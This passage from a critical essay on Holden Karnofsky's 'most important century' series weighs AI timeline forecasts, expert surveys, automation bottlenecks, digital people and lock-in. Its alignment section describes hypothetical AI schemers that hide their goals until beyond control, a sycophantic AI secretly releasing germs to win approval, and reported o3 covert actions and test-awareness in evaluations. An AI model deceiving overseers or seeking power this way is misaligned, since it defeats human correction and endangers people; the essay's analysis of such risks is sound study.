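| 2100 | 20% (5–35%) | about 67% | 8 times |

"Not much lower" is accurate for 2036 but a poor description of the other two rows, where Karnofsky's figure is more than three times Davidson's. Even the inputs Davidson considered quite extreme give only 35% by 2100, about half Karnofsky's figure. A little of this gap arises because Davidson was forecasting AGI, which is more demanding than Karnofsky's target, PASTA.

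Karnofsky's conclusion about the burden of proof holds up better than the phrase. An eightfold increase in the odds requires evidence eight times as likely to appear if transformative AI is coming this century as if it isn't. Good evidence can easily be that strong. The low end of Davidson's range requires a 38-fold increase, which is harder to justify but not absurd. Whether Bio Anchors and the expert surveys justify the eightfold increase is a matter of judgement, and a reader who thinks they are mostly guesswork should stay closer to 20%.

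Davidson's prior also changes the earlier argument about centuries. If one combines his 20% with the even odds that Karnofsky gave to each of his two later steps, the result is:

20% × 1/2 × 1/2 = 5%

This is 50 times the 1 in 1,000 that Karnofsky reached by thinking about centuries, and about a third of his final figure. Asking how long research projects take, instead of which century is the most important, removes almost all of the hundredfold gap. But the two halves are Karnofsky's own judgements about what AI would do, not neutral starting points, and someone who shares MacAskill's doubts would probably give lower numbers for both.

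### What past forecasts were like

Another common reason for doubt is that people have predicted human-level AI many times and have always been wrong. For a short study of these predictions, "What should we learn from past AI forecasts?" (2016), Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy read or skimmed several histories of the field and tracked down many of the original predictions to read them in context.

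He found that there really had been a period of excessive optimism, which peaked between 1956 and 1973. In 1962 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that machines would cause an explosion in science by 1978. In 1967 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, wrote that people would substantially solve the problem of artificial intelligence "within a generation".

Some of the most famous examples are less damning than they appear. Herbert Simon, another founder, wrote in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. But in the same passage he expected people to keep an economic advantage in many jobs, including operating earth-moving equipment and dealing with others face to face. *Life* magazine quoted Minsky in 1970 as predicting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky vehemently denied saying this, and the article was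 careless elsewhere, giving Alan Turing's first name as "Ronald".

After about 1973, few experts seem to have discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility, having learned from their earlier embarrassment. One collection of predictions includes only three about human-level AI made between 1971 and 1992. The boom of the early 1980s was mostly about "expert systems", programs that captured a specialist's knowledge of one narrow task, such as configuring computer orders. The phrase "AI winter" comes from a 1984 panel at which senior researchers warned their field against overselling.

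Karnofsky concluded on Cold Takes that there had been only one wave of overconfident forecasts, and he didn't think it justified a massive burden of proof for well-researched estimates today. That follows from Muehlhauser's findings, but Karnofsky quoted only four of Muehlhauser's five main impressions, omitting that the surviving forecasts are a narrow and perhaps heavily biased sample. Of the 65 in the collection, 46 came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit set of futurists from the 1990s, and people whom one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012. Muehlhauser took this as a reason not to draw strong conclusions from any pattern in the forecasts, which weakens both the sceptics' argument and Karnofsky's reply. Karnofsky was more open about the limits of the evidence in another Cold Takes post, on the track record of futurists in general, where he said that he had looked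 far and wide for systematic evidence and not found much.

Muehlhauser also checked whether a careful observer in the 1960s could have known better. He expected the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's 1965 critique of AI to be poor, but after reading it he thought it was largely correct, and for roughly the right reasons. AI researchers had hardly responded to it, and when they did, they often misrepresented it. The post mentions only Muehlhauser's guess that he would have found Dreyfus persuasive. The fuller history gives anyone making bold forecasts more reason for caution, because the specialists were wrong and had dismissed an outsider who was mostly right.

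The study's most useful comparison may be a 1972 survey that the post doesn't mention. In it, 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field estimated when machines would have adult human intelligence. About 27% said within 20 years and another 32% said within 20 to 50 years, so nearly 60% wrongly expected it by 2022. The median answer, between 20 and 50 years, is similar to Karnofsky's own even-odds estimate of about 40 years. A single old survey is weak evidence, and forecasters in 2021 had measured trends in computing power to work from, but it is still a reason to discount such forecasts somewhat. Karnofsky ruled out a massive burden of proof on historical grounds, but he didn't say whether he would accept a modest one.

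## Expert opinion: one survey, the outside reviewers and a missing field

In 2016 researchers asked AI specialists much the same question as the 1972 survey had, and Karnofsky put the results in the first row of his table of forecasts. He turned to a survey because he doubted that anyone could project a date by watching AI improve. *Are we "trending toward" transformative AI?* (Karnofsky 2021) says that AI doesn't advance through school grades as a child does. Chess programs, for example, were superhuman by 1997, long before any program could reliably tell photographs of dogs from photographs of cats. His friends in AI research also disagreed wildly about new results, and one might call a result huge while another called it minor. Averaging the guesses of many such people might still produce something useful.

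### The 2016 survey

In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues surveyed people who had published in 2015 at NIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. They contacted 1,634 people, and 352 (21%) replied. The team offered payment for completing the questionnaire, which took about 12 minutes. They left the subject out of the invitation to avoid attracting mainly people with strong views.

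The people who replied had fewer citations than those who didn't, and had spent about two and a half years less in the field. This probably did little to skew the results, because neither citations nor seniority predicted a person's forecast. Open Philanthropy was one of the survey's funders, so even this row of Karnofsky's table was not wholly independent of his organisation.

Most respondents gave a forecast for "high-level machine intelligence", which exists "when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They were told to think about feasibility rather than adoption, ignore jobs such as jury service where being human is itself an advantage, and assume that science would continue without a major disruption.

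A smaller group, chosen at random, answered the question in terms of jobs. According to the *2016 ESPAI questions printout* from AI Impacts, the research group that ran the survey, these respondents first estimated when machines would be able to replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then named a job they expected to be among the last that machines could do, and estimated when machines would be able to do it. After that, they forecast "full automation of labor", the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people.

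Grace and her colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The result was a 50% chance that machines could do every task within 45 years, by 2061, and a 50% chance that all labour would be automated within 122 years, by 2138.

The two dates are in the wrong order. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation, and full automation should come no later than high-level machine intelligence. The simple medians in AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) are also in the wrong order. Half the respondents gave years for fixed probabilities, and the other half gave probabilities for fixed years.

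| What machines could do | Years until a 50% chance | Chance within 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Truck driver's job | 10 | 75% |
| Retail salesperson's job | 13.5 | 60% |
| Surgeon's job | 30 | 20% |
| AI researcher's job | 50 | 1% |
| A job among the last to go | 100 | 0% |
| Every occupation | 90 | 0.01% |
| Every task | 40 | 10% |

At 20 years, the answers for every task and for every occupation differ by a factor of a thousand. The jobs group's answers also contain a smaller oddity. Its median date for every occupation is ten years earlier than its median date for one of the last jobs to be automated.

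Asking for probabilities instead of years also pushed the forecasts later. People asked when high-level machine intelligence would be 50% likely gave a median answer of 40 years, but people asked how likely it was within 40 years gave a median of 30%. The paper averages over the two formats because nobody knew which was more accurate.

### Whether the researchers had thought hard

Karnofsky reported the survey's answer to the every-task question as a probability of about 20% by 2036, 50% by 2060 and 70% by 2100, and noted that this matched his own forecasts. He also mentioned "much later estimates for slightly differently phrased questions", which he took to imply that the researchers "simply weren't thinking very hard". He gave those estimates, 2138 for all occupations and 2104 for AI research, in an endnote on Cold Takes that quotes Cotra's report. He concluded that the survey was consistent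 with his probabilities, "though potentially not very informative".

His figures are accurate enough, though the one for the nearest date is slightly low. In their 2022 critique, *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*, Simon and Vasco read 25%, 49% and 69% off the published graph.

His explanation of the late answers is less well supported. Asked how much they had thought about when high-level machine intelligence would arrive, a third of respondents said little or very little, 28% said a moderate amount, and 39% said a lot or a great deal. Some may have overstated how much thought they had given it, but the answers suggest that many had considered the question.

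Question order is at least as good an explanation. Before the jobs group answered the question about full automation, they had considered four occupations and had just tried to think of the hardest job to automate. Someone picturing a specific job that is hard to automate will probably give a later date than someone picturing "every task" in the abstract. If so, the jobs group had thought more about what automation involves, but focusing on the hardest case may also have led them to exaggerate the obstacles. AI Impacts described the effect of asking about specific jobs without claiming to know which answer was better.

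If the contradiction shows that respondents were careless, it counts against the 2061 date as much as the 2138 one. Karnofsky partly accepted this by calling the survey uninformative. But in his table he kept the answer that fits his view and mentioned the other only in a remark about phrasing, without its date.

The late answer conflicts with some of his forecasts more than others. It gives a 10% chance of full automation within 20 years, by 2036, so even this answer roughly supports his "more than 10%" for that year. But it puts the chance by 2100 below one half, while he said two thirds. The AI researcher question is arguably the closest in the survey to PASTA, and its even-odds date of 2104 is also later than his forecasts imply. The simple median for that job was 2066, however, so the date depends heavily on how the answers are averaged. He could answer that PASTA may come before machines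 can do every job, or even all of an AI researcher's job, and the definitions allow for that.

The posts leave out another large split. Researchers who had been undergraduates in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence in 30 years, while those who had been undergraduates in North America expected it in 74. On the North American figure alone, the chance would reach 50% in 2090. Davidson wrote in his summary of the growth report that a 20% chance of human-level AI by 2100 and Cotra's 80% were both consistent with what AI practitioners predicted. If so, those predictions give little reason to prefer one estimate over the other.

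Karnofsky used the survey only for dates, but it also covered what might follow, with results that partly support his argument and partly challenge it. Respondents gave a median 20% chance that technological progress would speed up dramatically, for example tenfold, within two years of high-level machine intelligence, and an 80% chance within thirty years. That is fairly good support for the productivity explosion in the series, though not for a sudden one. But when Grace and colleagues presented an argument that AI doing nearly all research would make progress more than ten times faster in under five years, half the respondents thought it unlikely to be right and 29% thought it likely.

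### The outside reviewers

The second kind of expert opinion in the series comes from reviews that Open Philanthropy commissioned. Karnofsky's post *AI Timelines: Where the Arguments, and the "Experts," Stand* describes the reviewers by discipline and links to their reviews. Simon and Vasco name the reviewers.

| Report | Outside scrutiny |
|---|---|
| Bio Anchors | Jennifer Lin, Julian Michael, Marius Hobbhahn, Roger Grosse, Rohin Shah, Sam Bowman and one anonymous reviewer |
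| Davidson on starting probabilities | Alan Hájek, Jeremy Strasser, Robin Hanson, Joe Halpern |
| Davidson on explosive growth | Ben Jones, Dietrich Vollrath, Paul Gaggl, Leopold Aschenbrenner, Anton Korinek, Jakub Growiec, Philip Trammell, Ben Garfinkel |
| Carlsmith on the brain | 23 conversations with experts, no published reviews |
| Roodman on long-run growth | None |
| Muehlhauser on past forecasts | None |

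This is considerably more checking than most blog posts rest on, and several of the reviewers are distinguished academics. Hájek is a philosopher of probability, Halpern is a computer scientist at Cornell, and Vollrath chaired an economics department. The scrutiny was uneven, though. Carlsmith's conversations helped him while he was working on his report, but they did not test the finished argument. Karnofsky defended not having Roodman's paper reviewed by saying that much of its analysis reappears in Davidson's growth report, which reviewers did see. He added the admission about Muehlhauser's study only after Simon and Vasco recommended that he address it.

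The reviewers of Bio Anchors disagreed most about task length. Those who thought Cotra too conservative believed the most important tasks would take little compute to learn. Hobbhahn, as mentioned earlier, criticized her single-valued trends. Garfinkel, who reviewed the growth report, doubted the long acceleration that Roodman's curve depends on.

Little of this appears in the posts. The summary of Bio Anchors includes the dispute over task length and says which way some reviewers leaned. *AI Timelines* gives the reviews one bullet point, where Karnofsky says in brackets that some contained "significant points of disagreement" but that none of these seemed to be cases where a report contradicted a clear consensus. He doesn't say what the disagreements were. Most of these questions had no clear consensus to contradict, so the standard was easy to meet. Someone who read only the post would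 know that economists had examined the growth report, but not whether any of them believed it.

In a critique written to test this post, Simon and Vasco judged the reviewers credible from brief descriptions of the positions they held, and said they had not analysed the reviews.

They did test how Karnofsky's forecasts follow from his sources, since he never explained how he weighted them. Four ways of combining the survey, Bio Anchors and Davidson's starting probabilities gave between 27% and 41% for 2060, compared with his 50%. They still thought his figure reasonable, partly because their curves were fitted to the forecasts for 2036 and 2100 and were less accurate in between.

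### A question without a field

Karnofsky said that his claims did not contradict any expert consensus and that no consensus supported them. He thought this was because it was nobody's job to study them. No degree or post makes someone an authority on all the fields involved. The reports draw on AI, neuroscience, animal behaviour, the economics of growth, history and the philosophy of probability, and the wider argument adds physics and engineering.

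Karnofsky wasn't sure that the question suited an academic field. Political scientists study how governments and voters interact, but people who want to know who will win an election look at a forecasting model such as FiveThirtyEight's. Similarly, economists explain why recessions happen, while traders bet on whether a price will rise. Forecasting transformative AI seemed to him more like election modelling or trading, and it doesn't clearly belong to any academic field. He acknowledged in an endnote that climate science is an academic field that invests heavily in forecasts.

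Karnofsky particularly objected to relying on AI researchers to forecast AI. He compared this to relying on solar panel or oil companies to forecast climate change. He granted that they have some of the relevant knowledge, but argued that forecasting a technology takes different skills from building it.

The survey offers some support for this. AI Impacts found that respondents' forecasts varied enormously, yet more than half of those asked guessed that they disagreed "not much" with the typical AI researcher. If researchers in the field regularly argued about the question, they would surely have noticed how much they disagreed.

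If AI researchers have no special authority on dates, however, it doesn't help Karnofsky much that his probabilities "aren't too far off" from theirs. The survey can still show that his view isn't eccentric among people who know the technology, but not that it is right.

### The insularity objection

Karnofsky expected even somewhat sympathetic readers to have doubts. They would think the claim wild and close to self-delusion, and feel that ordinary readers like them can't trust themselves to judge the arguments. They would see the people discussing it as few, alike and inward-looking, and worry that the whole thing may be "a story smart people are telling themselves", with charts to make it respectable. They would therefore think it sensible to wait until hundreds or thousands of experts have criticised one another's work and reached the kind of agreement that exists on climate change.

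Karnofsky said he had felt most of this himself. He agreed that the discussion was too small, homogeneous and insular, and rejected only the decision to wait.

The list of reviewers shows how hard it was to get people from outside the circle. Of the 18 named reviewers, eight had posts or funding connected to AI safety, AI governance or effective altruism, according to Simon and Vasco's list. They include staff of two Oxford institutes close to the movement, a member of DeepMind's safety team and a visiting researcher at Anthropic. These affiliations are from 2022 and may differ from those they had when they wrote their reviews. Knowing the subject is also a good reason to ask someone for a review. The other ten show that Open Philanthropy looked further afield, but someone worried about a small group of like-minded people would want more than ten outsiders across three reports.

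Karnofsky first replied that there isn't time to wait. He compared the arrival of transformative AI to a slow-motion version of the COVID-19 pandemic, in which the best available analysis points to something big but institutions don't recognise the pattern. He also imagined a world where greenhouse gas emissions had begun only recently and climate science did not exist. He thought it would be foolish in that world to wait decades for the science before cutting emissions.

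This reply is a strong argument against doing nothing for decades. But it doesn't establish how much to do now, and it works only for readers who already think the hypothesis has a fair chance of being true. The climate comparison makes the reply seem somewhat stronger than it is, because when we imagine that world, we already know what climate scientists later found. A cautious reader could reasonably answer that the priority is to build the missing field, and to spend modestly on everything else until it exists.

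Karnofsky's second reply was Cunningham's Law, which he had also given as a reason for publishing the series. He added that if everyone ignored every hypothesis that lacked a consensus, no true hypothesis could ever go from the fringe to acceptance. That is correct, but it doesn't require the public to act before specialists have debated a hypothesis thoroughly. Most fringe scientific ideas that gain acceptance do so because a few researchers take them seriously while everyone else waits.

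His third reply came from his years at GiveWell, when critics told him that if he demanded randomised trials for every way of doing good, he would miss some of the best opportunities. He came to agree. He asked readers to consider when their own standards of evidence would fail them badly. Someone who always waits for a consensus cannot be among the first to act on a tremendously important problem. He thought it worth accepting "some risk of self-delusion and insularity" for the chance to act early.

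Karnofsky counts the loss from ignoring a true claim but says little about the loss from acting on false ones. The size of that second loss depends on how many small groups are making equally grand claims, and he had conceded in an earlier post that most people who think their cause is supremely important must be wrong. There he advised comparing the quality of the arguments and the trustworthiness of the people making them.

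That advice is sound for someone able to follow it. Karnofsky addressed it to people who have investigated as far as is practical and found no flaw except the lack of consensus, but the sceptic he was answering had said, "I don't trust myself to assess those claims". It means something when an economist or a machine learning researcher fails to find a flaw, but very little when a layperson finds none after a weekend with a summary of a 200-page report. Laypeople sensibly defer to a consensus on most technical questions. The reply gives them a reason to keep an eye on the subject, but not much reason to believe Karnofsky's probabilities.

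### Forecasts since 2021

Later surveys let us check the explanation of the odd answers from 2016. AI Impacts (2022) kept the same definition of full automation of labour in a new questionnaire. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports a further survey of 2,778 respondents, carried out in 2023, and compares its results with those of 2022.

| Survey | Even odds for every task | Even odds for every occupation | Gap |
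|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

The contradiction persisted with nearly eight times as many respondents as in 2016, and after years of public argument about AI. It looks like a stable effect of how the question is asked, since inattention in one group of people can't explain why it recurred. This means that no single date from these surveys should be called "what AI researchers expect".

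The every-task date hardly changed between 2016 and 2022, then moved 13 years earlier over the next year, when ChatGPT made the abilities of language models widely known. Researchers seem to have been reacting to progress they hadn't foreseen. This supports Karnofsky's view that building AI doesn't make someone good at forecasting it, and it's another reason not to rely on the agreement between their 2016 answer and his.

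Karnofsky's even-odds date of 2060 falls between the 2023 survey's two answers, 2047 for every task and 2116 for every occupation. The every-task answer matched his forecast in 2021 but is now 13 years earlier, while the every-occupation answer is still 56 years later. A reader could use the newer survey to argue that his date is too late or too early, depending on which question they preferred.

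Karnofsky's claim that no field exists needs some revision. Epoch AI now tracks the computation and money that go into AI, METR measures the length of the tasks that models can complete, and the Forecasting Research Institute records predictions that can later be scored. In 2021 he could find no large, robust institution devoted to such questions, but there is now a small profession of AI forecasting, with shared data and public disagreements. Open Philanthropy has been a major funder of both Epoch AI and the Forecasting Research Institute, so the worry about insularity remains. Forecasters mostly study when powerful AI will arrive, and they have not reached a consensus. The question of whether this is the most important century still has no specialists.

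## Automation, digital people, misalignment and lock-in: the steps with less research behind them

Karnofsky's conclusion depends on a forecast of when transformative AI will arrive and on two later steps that the forecast does not cover. The first is that something would soon replace humans as the main force in world events, and the second is that this new force could build a stable galactic civilisation. He gave each step a probability of 50%, which he did not calculate from a model.

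In his acknowledgements on Cold Takes, Karnofsky credited Open Philanthropy's reports and years of discussion among effective altruists and rationalists (roughly, the circle around LessWrong). He had to rely much more on that discussion for what happens after the AI arrives.

### How PASTA would come about

Karnofsky modeled PASTA on AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. It began with random moves and learned from which side won each game. After an enormous number of games, it could tell good positions from bad ones without anyone having to write down what makes a position good.

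Science has no final score, so anyone copying this method needs a substitute for winning. Karnofsky proposed using the AI judges described earlier, and an endnote on Cold Takes explains how developers might train them. Later citations give some indication of which old papers were original. Developers could train one AI to judge originality from those citations, then use its judgments to train a second AI that is given only the paper and the earlier literature. The second AI could assess a paper as soon as it was finished, and its assessments could help train a third AI to write original papers.

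This is ingenious, but citations measure popularity as well as originality. An AI that learns to satisfy a judge will also learn to exploit the judge's mistakes, and much of Cotra's guest post on alignment is about that problem.

Karnofsky also expected AIs to become faster learners. Training a network from scratch takes a vast number of examples, but the trained network may pick up a new skill from only a few, as a student who can already read and reason can learn chemistry from a textbook. Developers would pay for one huge training run to give the AI general abilities, and it could then learn each science fairly cheaply. He had only "some preliminary evidence" for this in 2021, though the pattern is now familiar from language models.

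Once PASTA existed, it could copy itself, run the copies at different speeds and look for cheaper ways to make more of them. It might also edit its own mind and set off an "intelligence explosion", but Karnofsky's argument doesn't depend on this. AIs only as good as people at making more AIs would be enough to restart the growth feedback loop.

None of this came from a report. Neither Cotra nor Davidson studied scientists' work task by task to see how long each task takes and which ones a computer could take over.

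### Almost complete automation

Karnofsky acknowledged the gap about a month after finishing the series, in *Weak point in "most important century": full automation* (2021). He asked what would happen if AI could do only 99% of the work. It might propose experiments but be unable to run them, or run them but fail to get clearance from regulators. People might not trust it with jobs it could do. Even an AI that could do everything might have to wait for the results of real experiments. Karnofsky accepted that any of these could slow progress a great deal. He also accepted that the AI researchers in the 2016 survey might have been picturing AI slightly less capable than the survey's definition required, which would therefore have much smaller effects.

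The figure of 99% can mislead in either direction. If people still needed 1% of the original time, research could go up to 100 times as fast, enough for most of what the series predicts. But 99% of the tasks may take much less than 99% of the time. If a four-year project has 100 tasks and one is a two-year field trial, an AI that finished the other 99 in an afternoon would only halve the project's length.

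Many copies of the AI could run independent trials at the same time, but this would not help where scientists need the result of one trial to design the next. So even an accurate count of the research tasks that AI can do is a poor guide to how fast research would go.

Karnofsky replied that extreme automation need not extend to the whole economy. It might be enough for AI to keep improving computers, solar panels, robots for mining and manufacturing, and space probes that could build more computers where energy and metal are abundant. Each would help produce more of the others. He had used much the same list in an endnote to the posts on digital people to explain why workers without bodies could still cause an economic explosion.

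The list is short, but it includes heavy industry such as mining ore, building factories and launching rockets, all of which takes time and usually requires permission. In effect, Karnofsky answered a doubt about automating research with a claim about automating both research and a large part of the physical economy. Another of his endnotes offers better support. It cites Davidson's growth report for the view that fully automating research and development would probably be enough for explosive growth, even if people still had to produce the goods. That makes the physical bottlenecks less important, but the argument still depends on AI being able to fully automate research.

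Karnofsky admitted that he had not "thoroughly" shown that AI could cause an explosion in science without running into bottlenecks. He expected further work to support the claim, partly because of the short list and partly because he had talked to many people and judged which of them were well informed and making sense. Most people may well form beliefs on such questions this way, but outsiders can't check the reasoning, and Open Philanthropy had set up the Worldview Investigations team to make such checking possible.

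### Digital people

Karnofsky introduced digital people with the example of Jerry Rice, an American football star. In a late-1990s video game, a crude figure runs and catches roughly as Rice did, and it gets more lifelike with each new version. Karnofsky asked readers to imagine designers continuing until the simulated Rice joked with his children and filed his taxes exactly as the real one would. By then the simulation would have a mind that worked just like Rice's, and would be a digital person.

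Digital people could do everything the Duplicator's copies could, and they might also think thousands or millions of times faster than we do. Someone with a hard problem could make hundreds of copies of themselves, have each try a different approach and keep the most successful. Temporary copies could finish a job and then retire to a pleasant life, running at a slow speed that takes less computing power. Someone wondering whether to take up meditation could have a copy practise it for several years and report back. Karnofsky thought such comparisons might make social science as productive as physics. Digital people could also live anywhere a computer can run, which would make it far easier for them to settle space.

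Whoever controlled the computers would decide what digital people experienced. Karnofsky thought the result could be a world without disease or violence, or one in which owners copied people to experiment on them or force them to work. He therefore wanted digital people to have enforceable rights from the beginning.

Several details in Karnofsky's account of digital people come from Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em*, which tries to predict what a society of simulated brains would be like. Karnofsky's endnotes cite its chapters on how fast such people could run, how temporary copies could retire, and how teams could change speed so that each part of a project was ready on time. But he found the book "overly specific" in many places and did not expect the real future to look much like it. He and Hanson later disagreed about whether such a world would be stable.

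The series assumes that digital people would be conscious, and Karnofsky defended this with two thought experiments. In one, someone replaces Karnofsky's neurons one at a time with electronic devices that send exactly the same signals, until his whole brain is electronic. His behaviour never changes, so he concludes that he would never notice his experience fading, because noticing might lead him to mention it. In the other, he tries to persuade a digital copy of himself that it isn't conscious, and the copy disagrees for the same reasons he would.

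These arguments show only that nobody would report a loss of consciousness. Someone who thinks consciousness depends on the biology of neurons can still say that it would fade while people kept reporting it, and that the digital Karnofsky would be sincerely wrong about himself. That would be a very strange mistake, which is most of what makes the arguments persuasive.

Karnofsky also cited a survey in which 56.5% of philosophers accepted physicalism, the view that everything is physical, and 27.1% did not. He expected the vast majority of the physicalists to agree that a detailed enough simulation of a person would be conscious. The survey figures don't show this, since a physicalist can still believe that consciousness depends on what a brain is made of.

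Karnofsky's argument doesn't depend much on whether digital people would be conscious. Unconscious copies would be just as productive and just as sure that they were conscious, and they could spread through space and defend their values in the same way. Karnofsky thought the stakes would be lower if the copies were unconscious, but still high, because they would decide what life was like for everyone else.

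Feasibility is a bigger problem. Simulating a person would take a thorough understanding of what the brain does, software that reproduces it, a fast enough computer, and a virtual body and surroundings. The computer may be the easiest of these to get. Karnofsky noted that one costing about $10,000 could already do 10^14 operations a second, a tenth of Carlsmith's best guess for the brain. At a much higher estimate of 10^22, the hardware would cost about $1 trillion. But neuroscience was far from providing the understanding needed, and he knew of no good way to forecast when it would.

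Karnofsky thought digital people might come within decades only because advanced AI might do the neuroscience, so they aren't an independent route to a radical future. If PASTA doesn't arrive or gets stuck on bottlenecks, digital people probably won't arrive either, and bottlenecks seem especially likely in research on living brains. In his post on full automation, he said AI would need to replace brain experiments with virtual ones, learn much faster from real ones, or work out how to create digital people some other way.

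### Saints, Sycophants and Schemers

Misaligned AI is the other main candidate to replace humans. Cotra makes the series' case for taking it seriously in a guest post, "Why AI Alignment Could Be Hard With Modern Deep Learning". She begins with an eight-year-old who has inherited a trillion-dollar company and must hire an adult to run it, without references or a trusted adviser. The applicants include Saints, who sincerely want to help; Sycophants, who will do whatever makes the child happy in the short term; and Schemers, who want the company's wealth and power for their own purposes.

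The child could ask the applicants for their plans, but can't tell a good plan from a bad one. Hiring the adult whose decisions are most like an eight-year-old's would ruin the company. A trial period won't expose a Schemer who behaves well until it ends. The child stands for the people training a powerful AI, who can see how well it performs but know very little about why.

Cotra supported this with a finding about image recognition. If you show people several red objects of the same shape and call them "thneebs", they will expect another thneeb to have that shape, whatever its colour. Neural networks usually go by colour. Both rules fit the training examples perfectly, so training doesn't correct a network that has learned the colour rule. She thought motives might work the same way. A wish to help and a wish for approval could produce identical behaviour in training and lead to different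 behaviour only later.

A Sycophant could be dangerous because people sometimes approve of the wrong thing. In Cotra's most alarming example, an AI that earns approval for developing vaccines quickly might secretly release germs it already understands, so that it can produce a vaccine in record time. If people found out and penalised it, they might only teach it to hide what it does.

Her Schemer starts as an AI in training to design drugs. Learning more physics and chemistry nearly always leads to better drugs, so it develops a drive to understand both for their own sake. As it learns more about the world, it realises that it is an AI in training, that its trainers wanted it to care about medicine, and that they would change its motives if they knew about them. From then on it behaves exactly as a Saint would, until it is beyond their control and can start building enormous particle colliders.

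Cotra then set out where optimists and pessimists disagree:

- whether AIs will have long-term goals at all
- whether training finds honest models more easily than scheming ones
- whether AIs could keep watch on one another
- whether people will get enough practice on weaker systems first
- whether anyone would use a system they thought might be dangerous

She called her own view "fairly unstable", put significant weight on the pessimistic answers and gave no probability.

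The analogy explains very well why good behaviour isn't proof of good motives, but it is much less useful for judging how often training would produce a Schemer. The child's applicants arrive with their motives already formed, whereas training creates an AI's motives, and the people in charge can change the examples and try again. The thneeb example doesn't help estimate how often Schemers would arise either, because a network that sorts objects by colour has learned the wrong rule but isn't planning anything.

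Later events have provided some direct evidence. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering, and attributed the problem partly to a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This was a mild form of Sycophant behaviour. Evidence of scheming has come largely from artificial tests. In one set, published in September 2025 by OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research, OpenAI's o3 model took covert actions, such as withholding information it should have shared, about 13% of the time. Training against this reduced the rate to about 0.4%. But the retrained model was also more likely to recognise a test, and models behave better when they do. The researchers therefore couldn't say how much of the improvement was real, which is the same difficulty the eight-year-old has with the trial period. The tests show that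 models will sometimes deceive people, but not that a model can hide a lasting goal of its own throughout training.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Open Philanthropy already had a much longer treatment of the danger in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021). Carlsmith began with the idea that intelligence is an extremely powerful force, and that creating agents much more intelligent than ourselves is "playing with fire". If these agents had the wrong objectives, they would plausibly have a reason to seek power over people, because power is useful for almost any objective. He then divided the risk into six premises, each conditional on the ones before it.

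| What would have to happen by 2070 | Carlsmith's probability |
|---|---|
| Developers can afford to make highly capable AI that plans and understands how power works | 65% |
| They have strong reasons to make it and put it to use | 80% |
| Preventing unwanted power-seeking is much harder than making AI that merely looks good enough to use | 40% |
| Some of this AI seeks power on a scale that does around a trillion dollars of damage or more | 65% |
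| The problem grows until nearly everyone has permanently lost power | 40% |
| This loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplied together, these figures come to about 5%. A later summary, *Power-seeking AI and existential risk*, records that a year after making this estimate, Carlsmith raised it to more than 10%. Moderate changes to the individual figures could account for the increase, since adding ten percentage points to each of the first five raises the product to 12%.

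Some readers thought 5% far too low. Rob Bensinger, commenting on Carlsmith's announcement, *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, noted that it means about 95% confidence that no such disaster will happen by 2070, which seemed to him "an awful lot of confidence". Carlsmith had said he might add a percentage point or two for disasters that didn't fit all six premises. Bensinger's objection has some force, because a long chain of premises can make a danger look small when it could also come about in ways nobody listed. But Carlsmith's separate estimates show assumptions that a single overall guess would leave unstated, so a reader who disagrees with him can at least say which number is wrong.

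In her post, Cotra mainly argued that alignment is difficult, which is one of the six premises. She touched on whether people would use dangerous systems and whether they could correct problems in time only in her list of disagreements. The series gave readers a vivid account of how an AI might go wrong, but much less on why people wouldn't stop it.

Karnofsky recommended Carlsmith's report as further reading, alongside several books and a Vox article. In two endnotes on Cold Takes, he described the report as a set of premises that "would collectively imply the problem is a serious one". That is accurate, but he didn't mention in either endnote that Carlsmith thought the premises were probably not all true.

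His numbers also raise a difficulty for Karnofsky's claim that humans would probably lose their place. Suppose that AI of the kind Carlsmith described is possible. On his original figures, the chance that people then permanently lose power by 2070 is:

0.8 × 0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 ≈ 8%

If Carlsmith's later increase to 10% came entirely from the premises after the first, the figure would rise to about 16%. Karnofsky gave at least 50% to the wider claim that *something* other than humans as we know them would soon be in charge. The comparison is rough because PASTA is more powerful than the AI in Carlsmith's first premise, and because Carlsmith's deadline leaves little time for things to go wrong if the AI arrives in the 2060s. Even so, on Carlsmith's estimates, misalignment accounts for at most a third of Karnofsky's 50%.

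AI that does what people want can't account for the rest of the 50% on its own. If people remained in control of PASTA, it would be fair to say that humans were still the main force in world events, however strange the world became. Karnofsky's definition does allow for people destroying civilisation with weapons that PASTA had invented. Apart from that case, to reach 50% he had to be much more worried about misalignment than Carlsmith was, or think digital people were very likely, and he had no separate forecast for them. The 50% may still be right, but the research he cited isn't enough to support it.

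People who worked on the problem also disagreed, and Karnofsky acknowledged that there was "practically no consensus". He reported an informal survey, sent to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, in which answers ranged from below 5% to above 95%. In a more detailed private survey about "doom" before 2070, answers ranged from under 1% to over 50%. Carlsmith lists reports on scheming AI, AI takeover and AI-enabled coups among the team's work, but these all came later.

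### Lock-in

The stronger version of the thesis also requires that, if humans lost their place, whatever followed would last. Karnofsky discusses this mainly in part of one post on digital people. In *Weak point in "most important century": lock-in* (2021), he called that discussion "pretty hand-wavy" and said it had no in-depth technical report behind it, only some informal notes by the physicist Jess Riedel.

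Karnofsky's argument starts from why nobody has locked in a society before. Many emperors would have liked to keep their societies unchanged forever, but they died, and new generations with different values replaced the people they ruled. They also couldn't watch everyone, and droughts and shortages upset their plans. Elected governments usually allow change because they are still trying to make things better.

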